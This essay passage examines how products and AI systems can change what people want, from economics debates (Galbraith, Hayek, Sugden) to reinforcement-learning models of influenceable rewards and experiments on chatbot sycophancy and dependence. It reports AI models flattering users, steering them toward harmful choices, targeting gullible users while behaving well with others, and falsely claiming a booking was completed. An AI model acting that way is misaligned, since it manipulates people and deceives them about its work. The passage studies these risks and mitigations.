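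Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, thinks that economists should stop looking for consistent preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes attempts to correct people's choices for mistakes. Economists who make such corrections assume that removing the mistakes would leave a rational chooser with consistent preferences, but such a chooser may not exist. Thoma (2020) replies that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands this criticism if one rethinks why economists should defer to people's choices. Their criterion, after all, doesn't require hidden preferences.

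In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden instead judges an economy by opportunity, meaning whether people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for. He shows that a competitive market can achieve this even if consumers' preferences are inconsistent. A person who thinks this way regards her future preferences as hers, even if she doesn't know what they will be or wishes they were different, so she has no reason to limit her future choices.

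In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Schubert (2015) objects that people do want to limit themselves and that Sugden's ideal person is a poor model for the rest of us. In a reply with the same title, Sugden accepts that some people would like outside help resisting harmful and addictive products, but he considers such cases exceptional. He argues that most people doing their weekly shopping care more about a well-stocked supermarket with reasonable prices than about a shop full of unfamiliar things that might teach them new tastes. He adds that a market will sell people ways to restrict their own choices and then ways to escape those restrictions, so self-restraint may sometimes work only if the law forbids certain sales.

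The opportunity criterion is a good defence of selling B, but it doesn't support scoring recipes by their sales. If A and B are both on the shelf at a fair price, people have the opportunity they want, whichever sells more. If drinkers of B lose their taste for A and shops stop stocking it, the criterion is still met, because nobody is willing to pay for A any more. The case also seems less exceptional for a company that selects products by repeat purchases. If some products make people want things they would rather not want, selecting this way may well favour them.

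### Wants that the product creates

In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argues that in a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It can do this passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it as well, or actively, through advertising. He concludes: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

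Galbraith imagines a man whom demons torment every morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If he did nothing to create the demons, it makes sense to produce shirts. But if he bred them, and every shirt stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith compares economists who ignore how making goods can create the desire for them to a fundraiser who keeps asking for more hospital beds while the town doctor runs people over to fill them.

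He adds that wants which advertising can create aren't very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This doesn't follow. A smoker's craving on a long flight is urgent, and she wouldn't have it without cigarettes.

In a 1961 essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), the economist Friedrich Hayek called Galbraith's conclusion that wants created by production are unimportant "a complete non sequitur". He argued that few wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn nearly all the others from the society around them. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if novels didn't exist. Schools try to create a taste for literature, and even use writers to do it, yet we don't conclude that literature is worthless. Hayek argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make the whole of human culture unimportant.

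Hayek was right that an acquired taste can be worth having. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that producers could do this, arguing that each is only one influence among many and that the example of other consumers influences people more than any advertiser does.

A closed loop weakens Hayek's reply. Competitors cancel out each other's influence if they pull people in different directions, one towards tea and another towards coffee. But if they all keep whatever sells best in long tests, they may all move towards products that build habits, though no single company determines anyone's wants or tries to. A product can also change people after they buy it, an effect Hayek didn't discuss. But if buyers' tastes are as stable as they were in the sweetness trial, companies have little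 power of this kind, and Hayek's reply holds for most food.

The dispute is easier to judge if one asks how much better off the product leaves someone compared with the *baseline*, the course her preferences would have taken without it. Imagine a woman who has learned to love novels and has also become dependent on cigarettes. These invented scores show how content she is in each situation:

| | If she had never started | Now, going without | Now, having it |
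|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cigarettes | 0 | −4 | 1 |

Going from "without" to "having it" is worth 5 points to her in both cases, so she might pay the same for a novel as for a pack of cigarettes. But compared with never having started, novels have gained her 5 points and cigarettes only 1, before counting the price or the harm to her health. Hayek's novels fit the first row and Galbraith's demons fit the second. A purchase signal depends only on the difference between the last two columns, so it gives no information about the first column.

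Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a similar point about AI systems that recommend and persuade. Such a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are no longer independent evidence of their welfare.

The scores in the table are also comparable only if the woman rates her life with and without cigarettes on a single scale. If a product changes her standards as well as her wants, she may score the same life differently before and after the change.

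### The buyer before and the buyer after

Suppose someone has a full description of what a product will do to her, and we ask for her opinion both before she starts and ten years later. Consider four cases:

- **Coffee.** She finds it bitter and has no wish to become a coffee drinker. Ten years later she enjoys it every morning and is glad she took it up.
- **Cigarettes.** She doesn't want to become a smoker. Ten years later she smokes a pack a day and wants to quit.
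- **Vegetables.** As a child she hates broccoli and would happily go on hating it. Her parents keep serving it, and as an adult she likes it.
- **A snack that makes plain food dull.** She enjoys plain food and wouldn't want to lose that. Ten years later she finds it tasteless, loves the snack and is content.

The last case is hypothetical. The yoghurt experiment is the best evidence here that a food could affect people this way, but it is weak evidence.

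Most people would probably say that the vegetables did her good, the coffee was fine, and the cigarettes and the snack left her worse off. The snack is the most debatable, because she isn't complaining. These are the verdicts for and against each change, depending on whose opinion counts:

| Whose verdict counts | Coffee | Cigarettes | Vegetables | Snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Against | Against | Against | Against |
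| The later self | For | Against | For | For |
| Both, when they agree | None | Against | None | None |
| The later self, after informed reflection | For | Against | For | Probably against |

Judging a product by what buyers wanted before they used it gives the right answers on cigarettes and the snack, but it also rules out learning to like broccoli, coffee, or anything else they didn't already want to like. The rule works better for an adult who dislikes vegetables and decides to learn to enjoy them, because she approves of the change in advance. But people come to enjoy many of their best pleasures without planning to.

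The later self is right about coffee and vegetables but wrong about the snack. She is also wrong about cigarettes if she is one of the many smokers who don't want to quit. Her judgment is unreliable because the product helped shape it. A snack that changed her wants more would leave her even more convinced that it was a good idea. A company that scores products by repeat purchases relies on a cruder form of this judgment. It counts what she buys even when she says she wants to stop, and it gives the most weight to whoever buys the most.

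Counting only what both selves agree on never approves a bad change in these cases, but it gives no answer in three of the four. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would give a similar result if one treated the ten years as an ancillary condition. This approach might suit someone who wants above all to avoid doing harm, but parents deciding what to cook need one that gives an answer more often.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He compares a person at different times to a group of people who disagree, and recommends that she choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In a simple version with two selves, the value of a course of life is

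$$U = w\,u_{\text{earlier}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

where each $u$ is the score one self gives to that course, and $w$ is the weight of the earlier self. Suppose both selves would give a life with plain food 7 points. The earlier self gives a life with the snack 5, and the later self who actually lives it gives it 9. The snack's total is $9 - 4w$, so it wins if the earlier self has less than half the weight.

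Averaging gives an answer in every case and accounts for how strongly each self feels, so broccoli could pass if the adult likes it enough. But much depends on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing them. Averaging also still rewards makers for influencing what buyers want. If the maker changed the recipe so that the later self gave her life 11 points instead of 9, the snack would win unless the earlier self had at least two thirds of the weight.

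In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster examines how preferences form, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that if the only reason the fox doesn't want the grapes is that he can't have them, his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. He calls such preferences *adaptive*. They form without the person noticing, unlike preferences that someone deliberately cultivates. They also tend to reverse when the options become available again, while preferences that come from learning usually last.

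Elster's account identifies something that the other tests miss, but it fits these products badly. The child who learns to like broccoli had little else on her plate and didn't choose to change, so her taste looks adaptive. The snack eater has lost interest in plain food, which she can buy whenever she likes, whereas the fox lost interest in grapes he couldn't reach. Her preference therefore isn't adaptive in Elster's sense. One could extend his idea and object to any change that happens without the person noticing, but that objection would apply to the broccoli and most coffee drinking as well as the snack.

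A change in what a buyer wants passes the test of reflective endorsement if her later self, knowing how the change happened and what she gave up, is glad of it. In *Rational Fools*, Sen suggested the related idea that people can rank their own preference rankings. An addict may be better off with heroin given his tastes and still wish he had other tastes. Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes of value that people would endorse on reflection from those that come from pressure or manipulation. The test agrees with common judgement about coffee, cigarettes and vegetables. The snack eater would probably object once she learned why plain food had become dull.

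But she might not object. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a *willing addict*, who is dependent on a drug and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. This addict passes the test. One can accept that his addiction is his own business, or one can hold that some things are bad for people whether or not they mind, in which case both purchases and reflective opinions are irrelevant. The test also relies on the judgement of someone the product has already changed. A snack eater who can no longer remember enjoying plain food may know that she gave something up but not know how much it was worth.

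A two-month break from the snack might help, because if plain food began to taste good again, she could compare the two. The woman who likes broccoli would presumably still like it after a similar break, and the coffee drinker should get past any withdrawal headaches before giving her opinion. The method fails when the change doesn't wear off or when people are unwilling to take the break. In its sales figures, the snack company would see only that a customer had stopped buying.

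## AI systems scored on preferences they can change

The snack company sees only purchases, but a company that runs a chatbot or a video site can see every click, message and rating and use them to decide what its software does next. If the software also changes what its users want, the company has the same problem as the maker of recipe B.

### How clicks and ratings train a system

A *recommender system* chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person. A simple one predicts what the person is most likely to click on now. Others use *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. These systems can add up clicks over many steps, so they may show something that gets few clicks today if it leads to more next week.

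Chatbots learn partly from ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the highly scored ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before a release, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they use it.

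To see how such scoring can reward changing people, suppose the coffee company lets software decide which recipe to offer each customer. It chooses A or B every three months and gets a point for each can she buys in an average week. These are roughly the sales figures from the earlier example, except that the habit now forms or fades in a single quarter:

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
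| Newcomer | 10 | 8 |
| Regular drinker of B | 10 | 13 |

Over one quarter, the software does best by offering recipe A to a newcomer. Over two quarters, B scores 21 points to A's 20, and over a year it scores 47 to A's 40. B scores lower at first but makes up the difference by turning the newcomer into a regular. This is an *influence incentive*, which exists when an optimizer can raise its score by changing the people who produce that score. To learn to offer B, the software only has to try both recipes often enough for the later sales to show up in its score.

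### A model in which the scoring changes

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward for each move. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that rewards are fixed. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. A fixed reward can't represent both wishes.

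Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, is

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything about her that affects how she scores things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
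- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$ to $s'$ and $\theta'$.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to that step.

In the coffee example, the outside world has only one state, $\Theta$ contains "newcomer" and "regular", and the actions are offering A and offering B. One quarter of B makes the customer a regular, and one quarter of A makes her a newcomer again. Each row of the table above gives $R_\theta$ for one cognitive state, and it also applies to quarters the customer would spend in the other state. A newcomer considering a whole year of B gives it 32 points, even though she would be a regular for most of it. A regular gives the same year 52 points.

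Judging whether a system influenced someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way her cognitive state would develop if the system did nothing. Here, A can stand for doing nothing because it creates no habit. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every *policy* (rule for choosing actions) that maximizes it makes her cognitive state depart from the baseline. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "incentive" because it includes side effects that don't help the score. It also includes changes in belief, not only in preference.

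### Eight answers to whose score counts

*Alignment* means getting AI systems to act as people want. When a person wants different things at different times, someone has to decide which of her wants the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. With a horizon of a year ($H = 4$ quarters), these are the recipes each would choose for a newcomer and for someone who already has the habit:

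| Notion of alignment | What the system maximizes | Newcomer gets | Regular gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | B | B |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | B | B |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | A | B |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$, for the present quarter only | A | B |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{baseline})\, R_\theta$ | A | B once, then A |
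| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, with $\theta$ kept on the baseline course | A | A |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$, for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No $R_\theta$ total below the baseline | A | A |

Real-time reward scores each quarter by the customer's preferences at the time. Recommenders that add up clicks work roughly this way. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the changed person gives higher scores on average in the long run, changing her yields more real-time reward over a long enough horizon.

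An AI system can favour influencing a person even if she is against it both before and after. In one example, a person initially gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Once influenced, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She always prefers inaction, but the system keeps influencing her because that scores 20, while leaving her as she was scores 5. The comparison is valid only if a point means the same to her in both states, which may not be true.

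Final reward uses only the opinion she will have at the end. A system maximizing it would choose B even for a single quarter, because she would give that quarter 13 points once she had become a regular. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this. A paid rater judges a response after reading all of it, so the response can score well by flattering the rater or leaving things out. They admit the comparison is a stretch, because it assumes that reading a few paragraphs changes the rater's cognitive state.

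Initial reward uses the opinion she had at the start, and myopic reward uses her present opinion but looks only one step ahead. With either one, the system would maintain the habit in a regular but wouldn't give it to a newcomer. With initial reward, it would keep maintaining the habit even if she later changed her mind. Initial reward can also push someone into a life they turn out to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He becomes a poet and can't stand it, but a system that follows his original wish keeps encouraging him to write. Myopic reward fails on recipe C, the coffee that sells on novelty. Clickbait works similarly, because it gets a click now but loses the site some of its users' trust.

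The natural-shifts reward scores each quarter by the opinion the buyer would have had at the baseline. The system therefore gives a regular B for one more quarter, then switches to A because her habit would have faded by then. The constrained real-time reward allows only policies that keep her on the baseline course, so she gets A immediately. Neither reward gives the system an incentive to improve anyone's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

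This is a serious loss in some cases. For example, A could be plain pasta and B pasta with vegetables, which a child likes less at first and more once she is used to it. With the same numbers as before, real-time reward now gives the answer most parents would want, while constrained real-time reward keeps her on plain pasta for good. If B is instead a snack that makes plain food taste dull, most people would want the opposite answer. No rule that uses only these numbers can be right in both cases. Carroll and colleagues show this by using identical numbers for a man whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist and a tired woman whom an AI trainer could nudge into exercising.

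Privileged reward requires someone to decide which of a person's cognitive states the system should serve. A parent can decide this for a child who is learning to eat vegetables, but it is hard to see how a developer could decide it in advance for everything people discuss with a chatbot. ParetoUD avoids the decision by allowing a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the baseline in every cognitive state. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one state without making it worse for another.

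ParetoUD does permit some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may push Taylor toward either career. But such agreement may be rare. The newcomer gives a year of A 40 points and any plan that includes B fewer, so her opinion alone rules out B. The child's opinion would rule out the vegetables in the same way.

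Because these examples are small and invented, they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows everyone's scores and how they change. A real system would have to estimate both, which would make the choice harder.

### Earlier work on systems that change their own data

In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues studied learning systems that can raise their scores by changing the data they will receive later. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system designed to look only one step ahead may still do this, depending on how developers train it. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose one video at a time but optimized for how long people watched over the whole session. Repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results can, under favourable conditions, produce the same choices as planning the whole session.

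Also in 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that affect what they predict. They showed that retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data it helped create, even though a different model would have created data it could predict better. A coffee company that tests only on its regulars could similarly settle on B, because people who are used to B prefer it.

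Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how recommenders influence people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues built simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw, and found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted those tastes to make them easier to satisfy. The researchers chose how the simulated users would change, so the result shows what a system would do if people's tastes changed in that way. Records from real platforms are also hard to interpret. Facebook's two-year clickbait test found changes in how active people were, which could reflect lost trust as easily as changed tastes.

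### What weeks of conversation do to people

Researchers have now tested chatbots in randomized experiments with real people. In one, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed personal matters, some other subjects, and some whatever they liked. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or an AI.

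*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people who had personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. People who avoided personal subjects hardly changed. Nobody had instructed the model to provide emotional support.

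Shi and colleagues suggest that people found the AI better at emotional support than they had expected. If so, this is largely preference discovery, and what people want from a confidant may not have changed. The figures are also self-reported and may not match what people later do. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a paper by Fang and colleagues, apparently on the same experiment, that found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

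*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. Users of the agreeable AI had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI than users of the neutral one did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

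The shift towards AI appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick reaction to a pleasant adviser than a habit that builds up. But people felt more understood by the agreeable AI as the weeks went on. It kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the users, perhaps because they learned how to talk to it or came to trust it more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most clearly separates liking from wanting, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding it made the model warmer, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it wanted a relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. For four weeks,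 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost appeal and the cold ones had gained some. If both trends had continued, the cold versions would have caught up in a little over two weeks.

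The measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, people reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster. By the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no clear difference a month later.

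Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that persists while liking fades, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. But sadness at the end of a conversation isn't quite the cue-triggered urge in that theory. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret about saying goodbye. At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly on average.

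Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and 45% as both wanting and liking it more. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would fall into the first group. Most people in that group would therefore have been in it with a cold version too. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month.

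Which version a company would keep depends on what it scores. If it scores ratings, the warm versions do less well in longer tests, like recipe C. If it scores return visits, they might do better in longer tests, like recipe B, but the experiment fixed the number of sessions, so it couldn't measure this.

### Pleasing people without changing them

A chatbot can get better ratings by giving people what they already like or by changing what they like. To separate the two effects, a developer could use the method Google used for ads and compare ratings from people who are new to a version with ratings from people who have used it for weeks.

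People seem to like flattery from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try three unlabeled AIs, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In an experiment reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either flattered them or didn't. The flattered participants gave 25% higher ratings of how right they had been and were 10% less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the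 model again.

The flattering model pleased its users and changed their view of the conflict after one conversation, but this doesn't show that they came to want more flattery. A developer that scored responses on user ratings would still select the flattering model.

OpenAI made this mistake with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

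OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in a forum thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's account doesn't show that users' preferences changed. The update was public for only a few days, and people's existing liking for agreement is enough to explain the good test results.

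An earlier experiment with simulated users includes examples of both pleasing and steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to responses that supported them. The model learned to encourage them, which is pleasing rather than steering because the users had already said what they wanted.

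In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is a true influence incentive, because the model raised its later ratings by changing what the user did. But Williams and colleagues built this reward into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic.

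The researchers then tested what would happen if only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement but behaved well with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would barely reveal the problem.

### How close is the likeness?

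Schmidt and Gearhardt (2026), in *Like Meta, We Should Be Suing Ultra-Processed Food Companies*, argue that food companies and digital platforms both use consumer data, behavioural science and AI to optimize for repeat consumption. An endless feed and a snack that melts in the mouth both remove the natural moment to stop. Social media delivers likes at unpredictable intervals, like a slot machine, while snacks deliver flavour that fades quickly and leaves people ready for another bite. Schmidt and Gearhardt also say that food companies can now feed sales data through AI to adjust products continuously.

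The article begins with the August 2026 settlement in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17.1 billion over claims that it had designed addictive platforms. It also quotes internal messages in which Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to "pushers". These messages are decent evidence of what some employees thought, but neither they nor a settlement can establish how the product affects people. The article is also about social media, and a chatbot differs from an endless feed in ways that matter here.

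A rating is weaker evidence than a purchase that someone values what they got, because a purchase costs money while a click or a thumbs-up takes almost no effort. The person who scores a chatbot in training is also often a paid rater rather than the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that the system then has a direct incentive to influence the rater. Training on the rater's scores could still lead to flattery, but it wouldn't directly reward the system for giving users a habit. The process is most like recipe B when a company trains on its own users' feedback over time, as OpenAI partly did in 2025.

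Food companies sometimes revise their products at least as fast as AI companies do. Luckin Coffee launched more than a hundred drinks in 2024, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. But a chatbot also adapts within each conversation, without an update. Its developer can withdraw a bad version within a day or so, which is much harder to do with cans already in shops.

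Everyone who buys recipe B gets the same coffee, whereas ChatGPT responds differently to each user, even though it has one default personality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how training could exploit a model's ability to treat users differently. It isn't clear how much such tailoring matters in practice. When Kirk and colleagues let some of their models use a person's earlier conversations, it made little difference to how much people liked or depended on the AI.

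A food company can select a habit-forming recipe without modelling its buyers. A recommender predicts how a particular person will react, and a language model can learn a lot about her from what she writes. Either could therefore tailor its influence to her, even in a way it has never tried on her before. A language model can also give people reasons, true or false, which food can't. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model that couldn't complete a booking learned to claim that it had, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Advertisements use language too, but they can't reply to objections.

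Chatbots also differ from nicotine and caffeine in that they work mostly through what people read and believe, while the drugs act on the body whatever a person believes about them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm versions came to see the AI as more like a friend and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. People can give up a belief when they learn that it is wrong, but learning about nicotine doesn't end a smoker's dependence. The distinction isn't absolute, since people also get attached to things they know are machines.

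Another reason to doubt the comparison with addictive drugs is that liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked with a moderately warm version of the chatbot, not the warmest one. Sugar has a similar peak in taste tests, called the bliss point. By contrast, a larger dose of an addictive drug usually produces more dependence. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version people liked best. Companies that choose models by users' ratings could therefore end up at the level of warmth that also produces the most attachment.

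Physical limits restrict eating more than chatbot use, because conversation doesn't fill people up and chatbots are available at any hour. Chatting still takes time, though, so its most likely downside for most users is that they miss whatever they would otherwise have done. Kirk and colleagues think this displacement describes their results better than addiction does, because a month of use brought no clear benefit and, for most people, no clear harm.

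Researchers have measured preference change from both food and chatbots. The chatbot experiments are much larger than the food trials, with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people each, but they lasted only three or four weeks, while the longest food trials lasted six months to a year. They also relied mainly on self-reports, whereas the food trials often measured what people ate. The chatbot experiments used GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so newer ones could have larger or smaller effects. An AI company could measure preference change more easily than a food company, because it can assign versions at random and record what the same people do for years.

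## Ways to stop an optimizer from gaining by changing people

A company that measures how its product changes people can use the result to select the versions that people come to want more, or to prevent those versions from gaining an advantage. The coffee company has this choice with recipe B, which newcomers like less than recipe A but which outsells A once they have formed a habit. As a safeguard, the company might change how long it counts sales, how it turns them into a score, or whose opinion it asks. Governments can also change the prices and laws that the company faces.

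### Shorter and longer tests

AI researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes a system safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by separating several effects of the horizon. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the test, such as slowly teaching someone a complicated idea. It also makes influence less rewarding if the losses come before the gains. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one loses the recommender 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later video earns 100 points. The recommender breaks even with the second video and comes out ahead only from the third.

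But a short horizon can hide the costs of influence, as Facebook's one-month results did with clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

A short test can also reward a company for changes it has already made to buyers' tastes. B can win a one-week test because its regular drinkers prefer it, even though it loses among newcomers. To avoid this, the company would have to test only on new buyers, and an established brand eventually runs short of them. A chatbot developer has the same problem, since many people who try its new version have already used an older one or a competitor's.

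The company could instead score each recipe by the lower of its first-week sales to newcomers and its weekly sales after half a year. A would score 10, B would score 8, and C, the recipe people tire of, would score about 8.6. A wins, but the rule would also reject vegetables if children dislike them at first. Some habit-forming recipes could still win. One that sold 11 cans to newcomers and then built a habit as strong as B's would score 11 and beat A, even though the habit added nothing to its score.

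### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the horizon alone and change what counts towards the score. They start by separating out what they call *delicate state*, the parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what would be good. A person's political beliefs are an example. An action can raise the score by changing delicate state or in other ways, and a *path-specific objective* counts only the other ways. If $Z_a$ is how the delicate state would develop after action $a$, and $\bar{a}$ is some default action, the system maximizes

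$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a)$$

In their example, a software agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a coffee company that took people's present habits as given would not create a habit in newcomers, but it would keep selling B to anyone who already had one.

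In the coffee example, the habit stock is the delicate state and recipe A is the default. Over 26 weeks, B sells 311.6 cans to each buyer, but would sell only 208 if her habit stock stayed at zero. A sells 260 either way, so a path-specific objective ranks it above B. But it ranks C highest, with a score of 312, because nobody tires of C when the habit stock is held at zero. C's real sales are 232.7. The objective ignores losses as well as gains that come through changed preferences.

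The company could avoid this by treating boredom as an ordinary effect and only habit as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues similarly treat users' interests as delicate in their simulation, but not users' loyalty to the site, because they assume it is fine to earn loyalty with good service. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable without help from the mathematics.

In the simulation, a recommender chooses articles for ten types of user, who become more interested in the topics they see. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if the system does little harm without that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and say it is hard to prove.

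It is also hard to find out what people would have done if their preferences had developed differently. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't reveal this for effects that take more than one step, so a developer also needs a model of how people change. The coffee company could get close by using fresh samples of people, as Google did to measure changes in its users, and scoring B only on those. People in these samples would have no time to form a habit, so B would score 8 however long the company kept testing. Path-specific objectives have been tested only in simulations.

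### Limits on how far preferences may move

A company can also limit the change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule for AI systems that they call *bounded influence*. It compares a person's preferences under the system with the course they would have taken under a baseline:

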